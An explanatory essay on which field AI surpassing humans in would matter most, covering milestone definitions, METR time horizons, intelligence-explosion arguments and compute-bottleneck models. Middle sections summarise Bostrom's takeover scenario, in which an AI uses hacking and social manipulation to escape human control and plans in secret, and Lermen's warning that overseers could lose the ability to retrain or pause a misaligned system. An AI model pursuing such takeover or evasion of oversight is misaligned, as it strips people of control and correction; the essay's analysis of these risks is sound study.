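# AI better than humans at AI research, science, logistics or security: which matters most, and could they arrive together?

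## What does it mean to be better than humans at a whole field?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve faster at some kinds of work than at others. They may overtake human experts in some fields years before others, or in all of them at nearly the same time. Researchers disagree about which field would matter most, but they often discuss AI research, the rest of science, logistics and computer security. Some argue that AI research would matter most, because a system that builds AI better than people do could build successors that master the remaining fields. Others choose hacking, science, physical production or the automation of ordinary jobs.

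A model can beat expert auditors at finding flaws in software and still be unable to run a warehouse. It can forecast orders and plan where the stock should go, but somebody has to notice that a pallet is leaking and physically move it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could keep itself going without people. For them, the answer depends partly on the shortcomings of humanoid robots and on tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that workers have. But the contrast between software and warehouses is also a little unfair, because it compares one task with a whole operation. Security as a whole also includes practical work, such as getting a hospital to switch off a scanner long enough to update it.

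### What the four fields contain

AI research here means improving AI systems through software: ideas, code, data, experiments and training runs. Nearly all of it happens on computers. It needs chips and electricity, but making those is separate work that Cotra calls AI production, which includes everything from chip factories and their suppliers to power plants. A system could therefore be superhuman at AI research but unable to fix a burnt-out electrical transformer.

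Security means computer security, both attack and defence. Attackers look for flaws, write code that exploits them and move through networks. Defenders write patches, watch for intruders and remove them. Most of this work is digital too, though defence depends more on people because someone has to agree to install the patches.

Science covers all research outside AI, and it is the most mixed of the four fields in how much of its work can be done on a computer. A mathematician can work entirely on one, while a cell biologist needs an incubator and a geologist needs rock samples. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Mohseni, 2026) divides research into roles using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, a standard list for recording who did what on a paper. Formal analysis, software and writing are digital roles. Carrying out experiments often isn't, and supervision and raising money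 largely involve dealing with people.

Logistics is planning and carrying out the supply, storage and movement of goods, equipment and people. The planning is digital, but carrying it out takes trucks, cranes, forklifts and manual work, which makes logistics the least digital of these fields.

### Tasks, jobs and fields

Most evidence that AI "beats experts" concerns individual tasks rather than whole fields. For example, hundreds of experts helped build OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from jobs across the US economy. Models matched industry professionals on GDPval shortly after its release, but Epoch AI points out that the economic effects of AI stayed muted.

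One reason is that much of the job is done before the model sees a benchmark task. Somebody has already decided that the task is worth doing, gathered the materials and defined success. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to list the gaps between scoring well on a benchmark of AI research tasks and doing the coding work of a leading AI company. Real projects can involve more than 500,000 lines of existing code. They may come with a vague description and no ready-made tests, and several projects may have to fit together. The work also requires specialised skills, and the AI has to be fast and cheap enough to be worth running.

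A field contains many jobs that depend on one another, so an AI that outperforms people at nine out of ten may still be stopped by the tenth. But an AI that remains worse at several jobs can also outproduce the whole human workforce by being much faster at the rest. Comparing scores job by job isn't enough to tell which is the case.

### Cotra's removal test

Loose definitions have already caused arguments. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met that definition. Cotra disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 and called for clearer milestones. Cotra (2026) observes in *Six milestones for AI automation* that switching definitions can double or triple the median forecast for anyone who expects powerful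 AI within a few years.

Cotra proposes a thought experiment that compares how much output a sector would lose if every person were removed and how much it would lose if the machines were removed instead. Farming would lose 100% of its output without people, because tractors don't plant anything by themselves, and well over 90% without machines.

AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can first produce something without any people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing all the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people raises output. Chess is already at this last stage. A person paired with a chess engine can draw against another engine by deferring to their own engine on every move, but the person adds expense without improving the play.

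Some invented figures for a warehouse show how the test works. They are in thousands of parcels shipped per day, and "AI" includes the robots it controls.

| Stage | People alone | AI alone | Both together | Loss without people | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 40 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 60% |
| Adequacy | 40 | 5 | 125 | 96% | 68% |
| Parity | 40 | 60 | 200 | 70% | 80% |
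| Supremacy | 40 | 500 | 400 | 25% gain | 90% |

In the top row, the two losses add up to 160% because both columns include the same 60 parcels. People alone ship 40 of the 100 parcels and the AI alone ships none, so the other 60 need both, and removing either one loses them.

More generally, let H be the output of people alone, A that of AI alone and T that of both together. Removing people loses (T − A)/T of the output and removing AI loses (T − H)/T, so the two losses sum to 2 − (A + H)/T. The sum is 100% only if T = A + H, meaning that people and AI neither help nor hinder each other. It is higher when they help each other and lower when they hinder each other, as in the bottom row, where a 90% loss and a 25% gain add up to a net loss of 65%.

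In this notation, adequacy is A > 0, parity is A > H and supremacy is A > T. Parity is a fairly modest standard, since people may still add a great deal. Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point where firing a leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, which requires A > 0.75T. To meet that standard in the parity row, the AI would have to ship more than 150 thousand parcels alone, but it ships only 60 thousand.

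The test is hard to use for two reasons. First, nobody is going to run it, at least not early on. Cotra, who in April 2026 expected AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, thinks this could pass unnoticed, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it. Second, the test needs an agreed measure of output, which is easy for parcel delivery but hard for science. Mohseni argues that one indispensable aim of science is durable human understanding of the world. If output means that understanding, removing the people reduces it to zero however good the AI is, so AI can never reach even adequacy in science. Counting proofs or working drugs would give a different answer.

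### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of milestones that starts within AI research and expands to all cognitive work.

The lowest is the automated coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is Cotra's parity, applied to one part of AI research. The project's forecasting model defines it more exactly. If placed in the present-day company and given 5% of its computing power, the AI must be as productive on its own as the human coders would be without AI.

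An earlier milestone, Lifland and Jurkovic's "superhuman coder", set a far higher bar. It required running 30 times as many agents as the company had research engineers, on the same 5% of computing power, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A forecast date for one milestone therefore doesn't apply to the other. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog found even the newer wording unclear about where the milestone falls between replacing a few coders and replacing all of them, and suggested tracking AI spending as a share of payroll instead.

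The next threshold is the superhuman AI researcher, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. This is stricter than parity because it compares the AI with the world's best researchers, not the company's own staff. It is weaker than supremacy because a team of humans and AI might still beat the AI alone. The project has also described this system as making human researchers obsolete, but the test doesn't support a claim that strong. In the forecasting model, the measure is research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The AI must match a staff whose researchers are all as good as the top one.

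Top-expert-dominating AI extends beyond a single field. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another reader objected that "virtually" could mean almost anything, but the model includes a numerical threshold. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

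To count as superintelligence, the highest level, an AI must pass the same jobs test with a lead over the best humans that is twice their lead over the median professional. There is no obvious way to measure the best humans' lead across all professions, so this standard is more useful for modelling than for testing actual systems.

These milestones all concern cognitive work, so an AI could reach every one without doing any physical work. Even for desk work, ability at AI research is only a loose guide to ability at other tasks, and the project describes its own conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. Cotra's milestones do cover physical work such as warehousing, because they measure what a sector produces.

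### Time horizon and uplift

Forecasters need something they can measure before any of these milestones arrives. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length to find where it crosses 50%.

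METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how sharply success drops as tasks lengthen. If a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its 80% horizon is two and a half hours with β = 1, but only about 38 minutes with β = 0.5. So two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in how far people should rely on them.

An AI's time horizon is the amount of serial human labour it can replace, not the time it can work unattended, as people often assume (METR, 2026). The AI usually finishes much sooner than a human would. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from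 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The human times are also uncertain, because METR averages only successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend deserves more trust than any single horizon estimate.

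A bigger omission is work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can verify the answer. A computer can't verify a choice of research direction in that way. Horizons could therefore differ enormously between kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need little invention. Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder. In 2025 Lifland's central estimate of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder was ten years, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues doubted whether any finite horizon would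 be enough.

They now prefer uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. In the warehouse that is T/H, or 2.5 in the top row of the table, where the AI on its own ships nothing. Uplift measures what a field would lose without its AI, but not what the AI could do without people. The forecasters have to guess how the two are related, and Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20.

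Uplift is hard to measure. Employees who report their own speed-up probably exaggerate it, while controlled studies can understate it, because people who find AI useful are reluctant to join a study that might make them work without it. A figure for coding also overstates the effect on research. If a ten-day project consists of five days of writing code and five of waiting for experiments to run, doubling the coding speed cuts it to seven and a half days, a speed-up of a third, and even instant coding would only halve it. This is why Lifland and colleagues consider a given acceleration of overall AI progress much more significant than the same multiplier on employees' productivity.

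## Why might AI research be the decisive field?

Speeding up AI progress would matter more than speeding up shipping or drug discovery by the same amount if better AI could then take over those fields. People have made versions of this argument for more than sixty years, though the early ones didn't single out AI research as clearly as the recent ones do.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's superpowers

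In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more to reach that of a human baby, and a little more to reach that of a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to then advance faster than ever before, with medicine making "giant strides every month", and he guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

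Good gave the argument its best-known form three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

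Good's argument doesn't by itself make AI research decisive, because his machine already surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work. AI research is decisive only if a machine that is excellent at designing AI, but perhaps mediocre at everything else, could start the same process.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) replaced intelligence in the intelligence explosion argument with any "self-amplifying" capacity, meaning one where an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. His example is programming ability. He added that the process could in principle begin with a system far below human level overall, although he knew of no clear case.

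Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, covering both AI research and rival fields. The table follows the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these superpowers, and matches each one to the nearest of the four fields.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for | Nearest field |
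|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence | AI research |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | None |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support | None |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping control | Security |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport | Science |
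| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | Logistics, in part |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Cotra's standard for supremacy is lower, requiring only that human involvement hinders the work within one sector.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly able to help improve itself. Eventually it does most of that work, and an intelligence explosion follows in which it may develop whichever superpowers it still lacks. It then plans in secret before acting openly. In this scenario, the AI needs intelligence amplification early but can develop hacking and the other superpowers later.

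### The argument in four premises

Recent writers talk less about takeover and more about what happens inside AI companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are the most prominent example. The authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work from the inside but also have a commercial interest in it. They argue that automated AI research could produce systems that rapidly overtake human experts in most domains. Their case, extended to the question of which field matters most, comes down to four premises:

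1. AI can take over AI research before it can take over most other work.
2. Once it does, AI progress speeds up.
3. The faster progress produces systems that surpass people in science, logistics, security and other fields.
4. Those systems arrive before AI would have surpassed people in those fields without the detour through AI research.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone who thinks AI will soon do all AI research may still doubt that this will help much with growing cells or unloading ships.

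### Why AI might take over AI research early

Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work. It is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large advantage over its competitors. AI companies also have more data and expertise on their own working methods than anyone else does, and they can train frontier models on that data.

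The measures matter because reinforcement learning works best on results that a computer can check, such as whether a change to training code makes the model learn faster.

The data and expertise help in a more ordinary way. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. It points out that staff at AI companies know which tasks suit their models, and that they develop and test new models with their own work in mind. One employee at the workshop said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

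But the premise covers all of AI research, and some of it is much easier to score than the rest. Toner and colleagues divide the work roughly between research engineers, who write experiment code, fix bugs and collect data, and research scientists, who form hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which experiments should get computing power. A computer can check much of the engineers' work, but it can't check whether the scientists chose the right direction, and nobody finds out what the rejected hypotheses would have yielded.

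In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) also distinguishes research that makes AI more capable from alignment research, which tries to make AI behave as people intend. Capability research has benchmarks in code and mathematics, but alignment research mostly lacks comparable ones because honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define precisely enough to score. AI could therefore automate capability research first, which would be enough to speed up progress and would leave safety work behind.

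Another difficulty is that most of these reasons apply just as well to other fields. Hacking is digital, and a break-in has an obvious measure of success. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof more reliably than it can check a research result. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could become superhuman in cyber and mathematics "long before" it is superhuman in general. The reasons support the claim that AI will surpass humans at AI research early, but they don't show that this will happen before it surpasses them in other fields.

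AI research differs from the other fields because a better AI researcher can start work on its own successor almost immediately. Using a better chip design requires manufacturing and construction that typically take years, and a better vaccine doesn't help anyone design vaccines. This advantage makes automating AI research much more valuable, though no easier.

### How much speed-up does the argument need?

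The second premise, that AI progress speeds up, holds only if the extra research effort outweighs whatever slows progress: new ideas getting harder to find, scarce computing power, tasks that AI can't yet do and training runs that take months. Estimates of the resulting speed-up vary enormously. Even without an explosion in AI progress, AI research could still lead to AI that is better than humans in the other fields, as long as automating it first is faster than working on those fields directly.

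Suppose that at today's pace AI would surpass people in some field after D years, but that it takes over AI research after R years and progress then runs s times as fast. If R is less than D, AI surpasses people in that field after R + (D − R)/s years. With invented figures of D = 10, R = 3 and s = 5, that takes 4.4 years instead of ten. Even with s = 2, it takes only 6.5 years.

If four of the seven years remaining after AI takes over AI research are spent waiting for cells to grow or factories to be built, and better AI can't shorten those waits, then with s = 5 the field now takes 7.6 years. If a field was only two years away, AI surpasses humans in it before taking over AI research, so the fourth premise is false for that field. If hacking is such a field, AI's takeover of AI research can't be what produces superhuman hacking, though it may still affect biology afterwards.

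AI will take over AI research gradually. Companies already use their models to build the next ones, so AI-assisted AI research will have contributed to any system that surpasses people in biology or logistics. The fourth premise is therefore best read as the claim that most of the remaining progress in the other fields will come after AI has taken over most AI research.

### What would carry the gains into other fields?

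Chalmers's analysis is most useful for the third premise. An explosion in a self-amplifying ability G, such as programming, brings an explosion in another ability H that people care about, such as doing science, only if raising G far enough would always produce any given level of H. Chalmers calls this loose tracking. G and H need not rise at the same rate, and whether H loosely tracks G is an empirical question for each H. He found the link more plausible for science than for happiness.

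He then weakened the condition, which helps the argument a lot. G only has to track the ability to build systems that have H, not H itself. For example, an AI that does AI research needn't know any biology if it can build a system that does.

The same analysis shows how long the detour might be. If each generation of AI is 10% better than the last at designing AI, a hundredfold gain in design ability (G) takes 49 generations. Chalmers considers a case in which a hundredfold gain in H requires a thousandfold gain in G. That would take 73 generations, so the hundredfold gain in H would come 24 generations after the hundredfold gain in G. If every generation needed a three-month training run, a current length for large runs according to Chan and colleagues, the lag would be six years. The 10% is invented and later generations might be much quicker to make, but the example shows that Good's logic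 alone doesn't establish that the other fields would follow soon.

Skill at AI research may also not be enough to build an AI biologist. AI agents working on AI research can test a change and see the result quickly, but Chan and colleagues warn that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the real world. An editor raised an early version of this objection in a note at the end of Good's 1962 essay. The editor suggested that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields because they draw clues from experiences that can't be put into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, but a better one is a lab technician who can tell that a culture looks wrong.

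Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the link between intelligence and design ability. Chalmers had argued that Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet this small difference let him design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. He also objects that one success at the start of computing is little evidence that such gains would continue through many generations.

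The point about Turing's contemporaries does little to weaken an argument that starts from AI research, because that argument assumes design skill rather than deriving it from intelligence. But it makes the later step from AI research to other fields harder to defend. If people can have either intelligence or design ability without the other, a machine that is brilliant at designing AI could be ordinary at everything else. To become good at other fields, it would have to build systems for them, with whatever data and feedback those fields allow.

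### Couldn't hacking or money do the same job?

If an AI that excels at AI research can obtain the other superpowers on Bostrom's list, an AI that excels at one of the others might be able to obtain skill at AI research. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* agreed that intelligence amplification looked the most important of the six but doubted that it was the only one that would be enough. An AI with extraordinary powers of persuasion could get human AI researchers to help it, and one that excelled at hacking or business could raise the money to hire them. Bostrom made a related point in an earlier chapter, which *Superintelligence 5* covers, that different forms of superintelligence could each lead to the others.

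Another participant imagined an AI that only traded shares, but did it well enough to make trillions of dollars, which its owners could spend on research into more general AI. One skeptic expected people to shut the stock markets, or go back to signing paper on the trading floor, before they let a single trader become that dominant. Another thought a trading system would have to buy and run companies to get beyond some billions of dollars. Someone else was more worried about an AI running a shipping conglomerate, because it would know how to deal with the physical world.

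The objection does refute one claim, that AI must surpass people at AI research before any other ability can lead to general superiority. An AI that is superhuman at hacking or trading could come first and then acquire the research.

This is much less damaging to the idea that AI research is the step that matters, because every one of these routes depends on it. The persuader recruits AI researchers, the trader hires them, and the hacker steals their models or hardware. None of this makes any system better at biology until a human or machine builds a better system. A hacker that copies the world's best model still needs research to get a better one. Money does compound, and a hacker can use each computer it captures to attack others, but both give an AI more resources without making it more capable.

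The symmetry also depends on Bostrom's very high threshold. An AI better at hacking or trading than the rest of civilisation combined can get hold of nearly anything, including a research laboratory. But an AI only slightly better than the best human trader makes its owners some money, while one slightly better than the best human AI researchers makes the next AI researcher better. It also doesn't need to steal or deceive to get the chance. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate their own research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the side effects.

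A stronger version of the objection is that an AI with superhuman hacking skills might do enough damage, or seize enough power, without becoming more capable. In that case, it wouldn't matter that only research makes AI better.

### Three meanings of "decisive"

People who call AI research decisive may mean that it is the field where AI will first surpass humans, that surpassing humans there will have the largest effect, or that events will be hard to steer afterwards. One of these claims can be true without the others, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

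Whether AI research comes first is the easiest question to test and matters least. Chan and colleagues only say that AI may well take over AI research before most other work, and their remark about cyber and mathematics allows that other fields could come earlier. If AI surpasses humans at hacking a year before it does at AI research, that would be bad for hospitals and banks, but we would learn little about which of the two will change the world more.

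The claim about effect depends on all the premises, because most of the effect would come through other fields. Toner and colleagues list science and engineering, military strategy, manufacturing and cyber operations among the areas that fully automated AI research might reach if no lasting bottleneck prevents it. The main rival view is that automating ordinary work across the economy would have a bigger effect than automating research.

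Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, raised a more basic doubt. Bostrom had observed that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over their surroundings. Davis replied that the much larger increases before humans appeared gave no such power. A superintelligent machine might have as much power over us as we have over mice, or as little as elephants have over us. Chan and colleagues similarly concede that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

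Most of these writers worry about a different problem, losing the ability to steer. METR says it focuses on AI research because it is hard to set any limit on the risk from systems that can substantially improve themselves. In its comments on the US government's AI action plan, METR lists automated AI research among the capabilities that would amplify other risks from AI.

Lermen estimates that ten thousand automated researchers, each producing a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about a hundred million words a day, so they would see about one ten-thousandth of the output and rely on machine-written summaries for the rest. Lermen argues that if a strongly superhuman system then turned out to have the wrong goals, its developers might no longer be able to retrain it, pause it or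 go back to an earlier version.

AI research could be the field where people lose control even if AI surpasses them at hacking and mathematics first. Nor does AI have to surpass people in biology or logistics beforehand, because a company could stop understanding its own research while its models were still very bad at warehouse work. AI research would be decisive in this sense only if progress were fast enough, or oversight weak enough, that mistakes happened faster than people could correct them. The experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about whether that is likely. Some expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, and others expected a much earlier plateau. Because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works, Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter. They also think that a huge acceleration could take place in secret inside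 a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside it.

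## How far could automated AI research speed itself up?

A company's chips limit how much computing it can do, but better software gets more research out of the same chips. Suppose copies of one AI model do all of a company's AI research, and they find a way to run that model on half the computing power. The company can then run twice as many copies to look for the next improvement. Because the team has doubled, progress speeds up if another improvement of the same size takes less than twice as much work as the last one, and slows down if it takes more.

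An automated research team could be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about half a million tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million human researchers, within a factor of ten, if an expert-level model needs about as much computing power as today's models do. It may need far more at first. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

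### When does progress speed up?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research nonprofit Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to show when a growing team of AIs can outpace the rising difficulty of research. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, and progress fizzles out.

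But if the second doubling requires only three papers and the third four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If this pattern continues, efficiency in the toy model becomes infinite after eight months. Nobody expects that, so something must slow the process before then.

The returns to research effort, r, measure how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. One doubling of software therefore requires the total to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Since the workforce has also doubled, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

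The table shows ten doublings, which add up to roughly a thousandfold gain, if the first takes a month.

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 4.8 months | 24.6 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 11 days | 6.3 months |
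| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 4 days | 4.4 months |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1, but software could improve a lot in the first year either way. The first five doublings take 4 months with r = 1.2 and 7.3 months with r = 0.8. Even with r = 0.7, where each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, Forethought finds that software would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this with the current yearly improvement in leading systems, which also depends on buying more and better chips.

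### Where do the estimates of r come from?

Researchers can't yet measure r in a fully automated laboratory, so they estimate it from past human research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling as a stand-in for research effort. They compared the growth in papers with estimates of how quickly software in each area had become more efficient. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

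These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% credible interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so even its low end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two areas run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so progress there could either die out or accelerate sharply.

Counting papers on language models also misses a lot of relevant work from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a way of passing information around a layer of a neural network, which owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second approach, using OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers since late 2022. Each year, spending grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled. If computing power counts for two-thirds of the research input and staff for one-third,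 these figures give an r of about 0.96.

So two reasonable ways of measuring research effort put r on opposite sides of the threshold. The second leaves out academic research, which also benefits OpenAI and has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's own research. Including it would raise r.

It is also unclear what counts as a doubling of software. Existing estimates mostly use the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run the model. Neither measure accounts for how clever the researchers are, which matters because even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would be of little use to a laboratory. If greater intelligence helps more than greater numbers, r could be higher than estimated. *State of play of AI progress*, a skeptical essay from Interconnects,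 points to a bias that could make the estimates too high. Companies work hard on a test once their current methods can handle it, so the computing power needed to pass that test may fall quickly without a similar improvement in general intelligence.

### The tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues used the estimates from paper counts to calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They started from today's pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, and assumed that r stays constant and that there are no other bottlenecks.

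Their equation for software quality A is dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × A^λ, where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress gets when the number of researchers doubles, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns r are λ/β, and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

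The λ value of 1.40 seems high. It means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although people usually expect a larger team to duplicate some of its work. The table above uses λ = 1, which means that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With the same r of about 1.39 but λ = 1, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, but the pace depends on λ as well as r.

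On the other hand, the calculation's starting point may be too cautious. It is the pace today's human researchers achieve with AI help, and it doesn't include an immediate jump from adding millions of AI researchers. Forethought guesses that this jump alone could cut the doubling time to a month or two. Whether that happens depends mostly on how much AI researchers can do without more chips for their experiments.

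### Would computing power run out?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a laboratory adds researchers but no chips, more and more of them will be waiting for experiments. Economists describe how well one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard formula with equal weights, research output F depends on computing power K and labour L:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

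Suppose K, L and F all start at 1 and σ is 0.7, so that ρ is about −0.43. With the same chips, ten times as many researchers raise output 2.4-fold, and a hundred times as many raise it 3.7-fold. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and output approaches (½)^(1/ρ), so even unlimited researchers, however brilliant, would raise research output only about fivefold.

That fivefold gain wouldn't last with a fixed supply of chips either. If each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last, the first three doublings would take a fifth, two-fifths and four-fifths as long as a doubling did before automation. The fourth would take 1.6 times as long.

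The elasticity of 0.7 comes from manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, used it to argue that a shortage of computing power could soon end a software-driven acceleration, but acknowledged that they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. That gap matters because the ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. It is 2 at σ = 0.5, about 32 at σ = 0.83 and 512 at σ = 0.9, and there is no ceiling at σ = 1. The ceiling also depends on the weights. With σ = 0.7, giving computing power two-thirds of the weight lowers the ceiling from 5 to 2.6, and giving it one-third raises it to 13.

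In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) replied that AI research may differ from manufacturing because researchers can choose more informative experiments, while factory workers can do little to change how many parts a machine makes in an hour. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could catch bugs before a run starts, study each result in more depth and stop a run once they have the answer. They could also work on prompts or on the software around a model, which needs fewer large experiments.

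The simple formula also fits the history of AI badly. Since 2012, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred-million-fold, and research labour perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. With an elasticity of 0.7, the formula has implications that seem wrong. If the two inputs are in balance today, extra researchers would have been almost worthless in 2012. If they were in balance in 2012, most of the chips added since would be almost worthless now.

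This objection is somewhat weaker if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models have also grown, so the number of such experiments a company can run has grown much less than its computing power.

### Two incompatible measurements

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They looked at how each company's computing power per employee changed with wages and the price of computing between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys a lot more computing when computing gets cheaper relative to staff, computing and staff are probably good substitutes.

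Their first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power was 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily replace chips. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

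The results differ because computing got cheaper, but the largest models grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The question is hard to settle with 27 yearly observations, especially as the authors had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That ratio comes from a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second analysis, it fixes the number of frontier experiments a company can run, which should vary.

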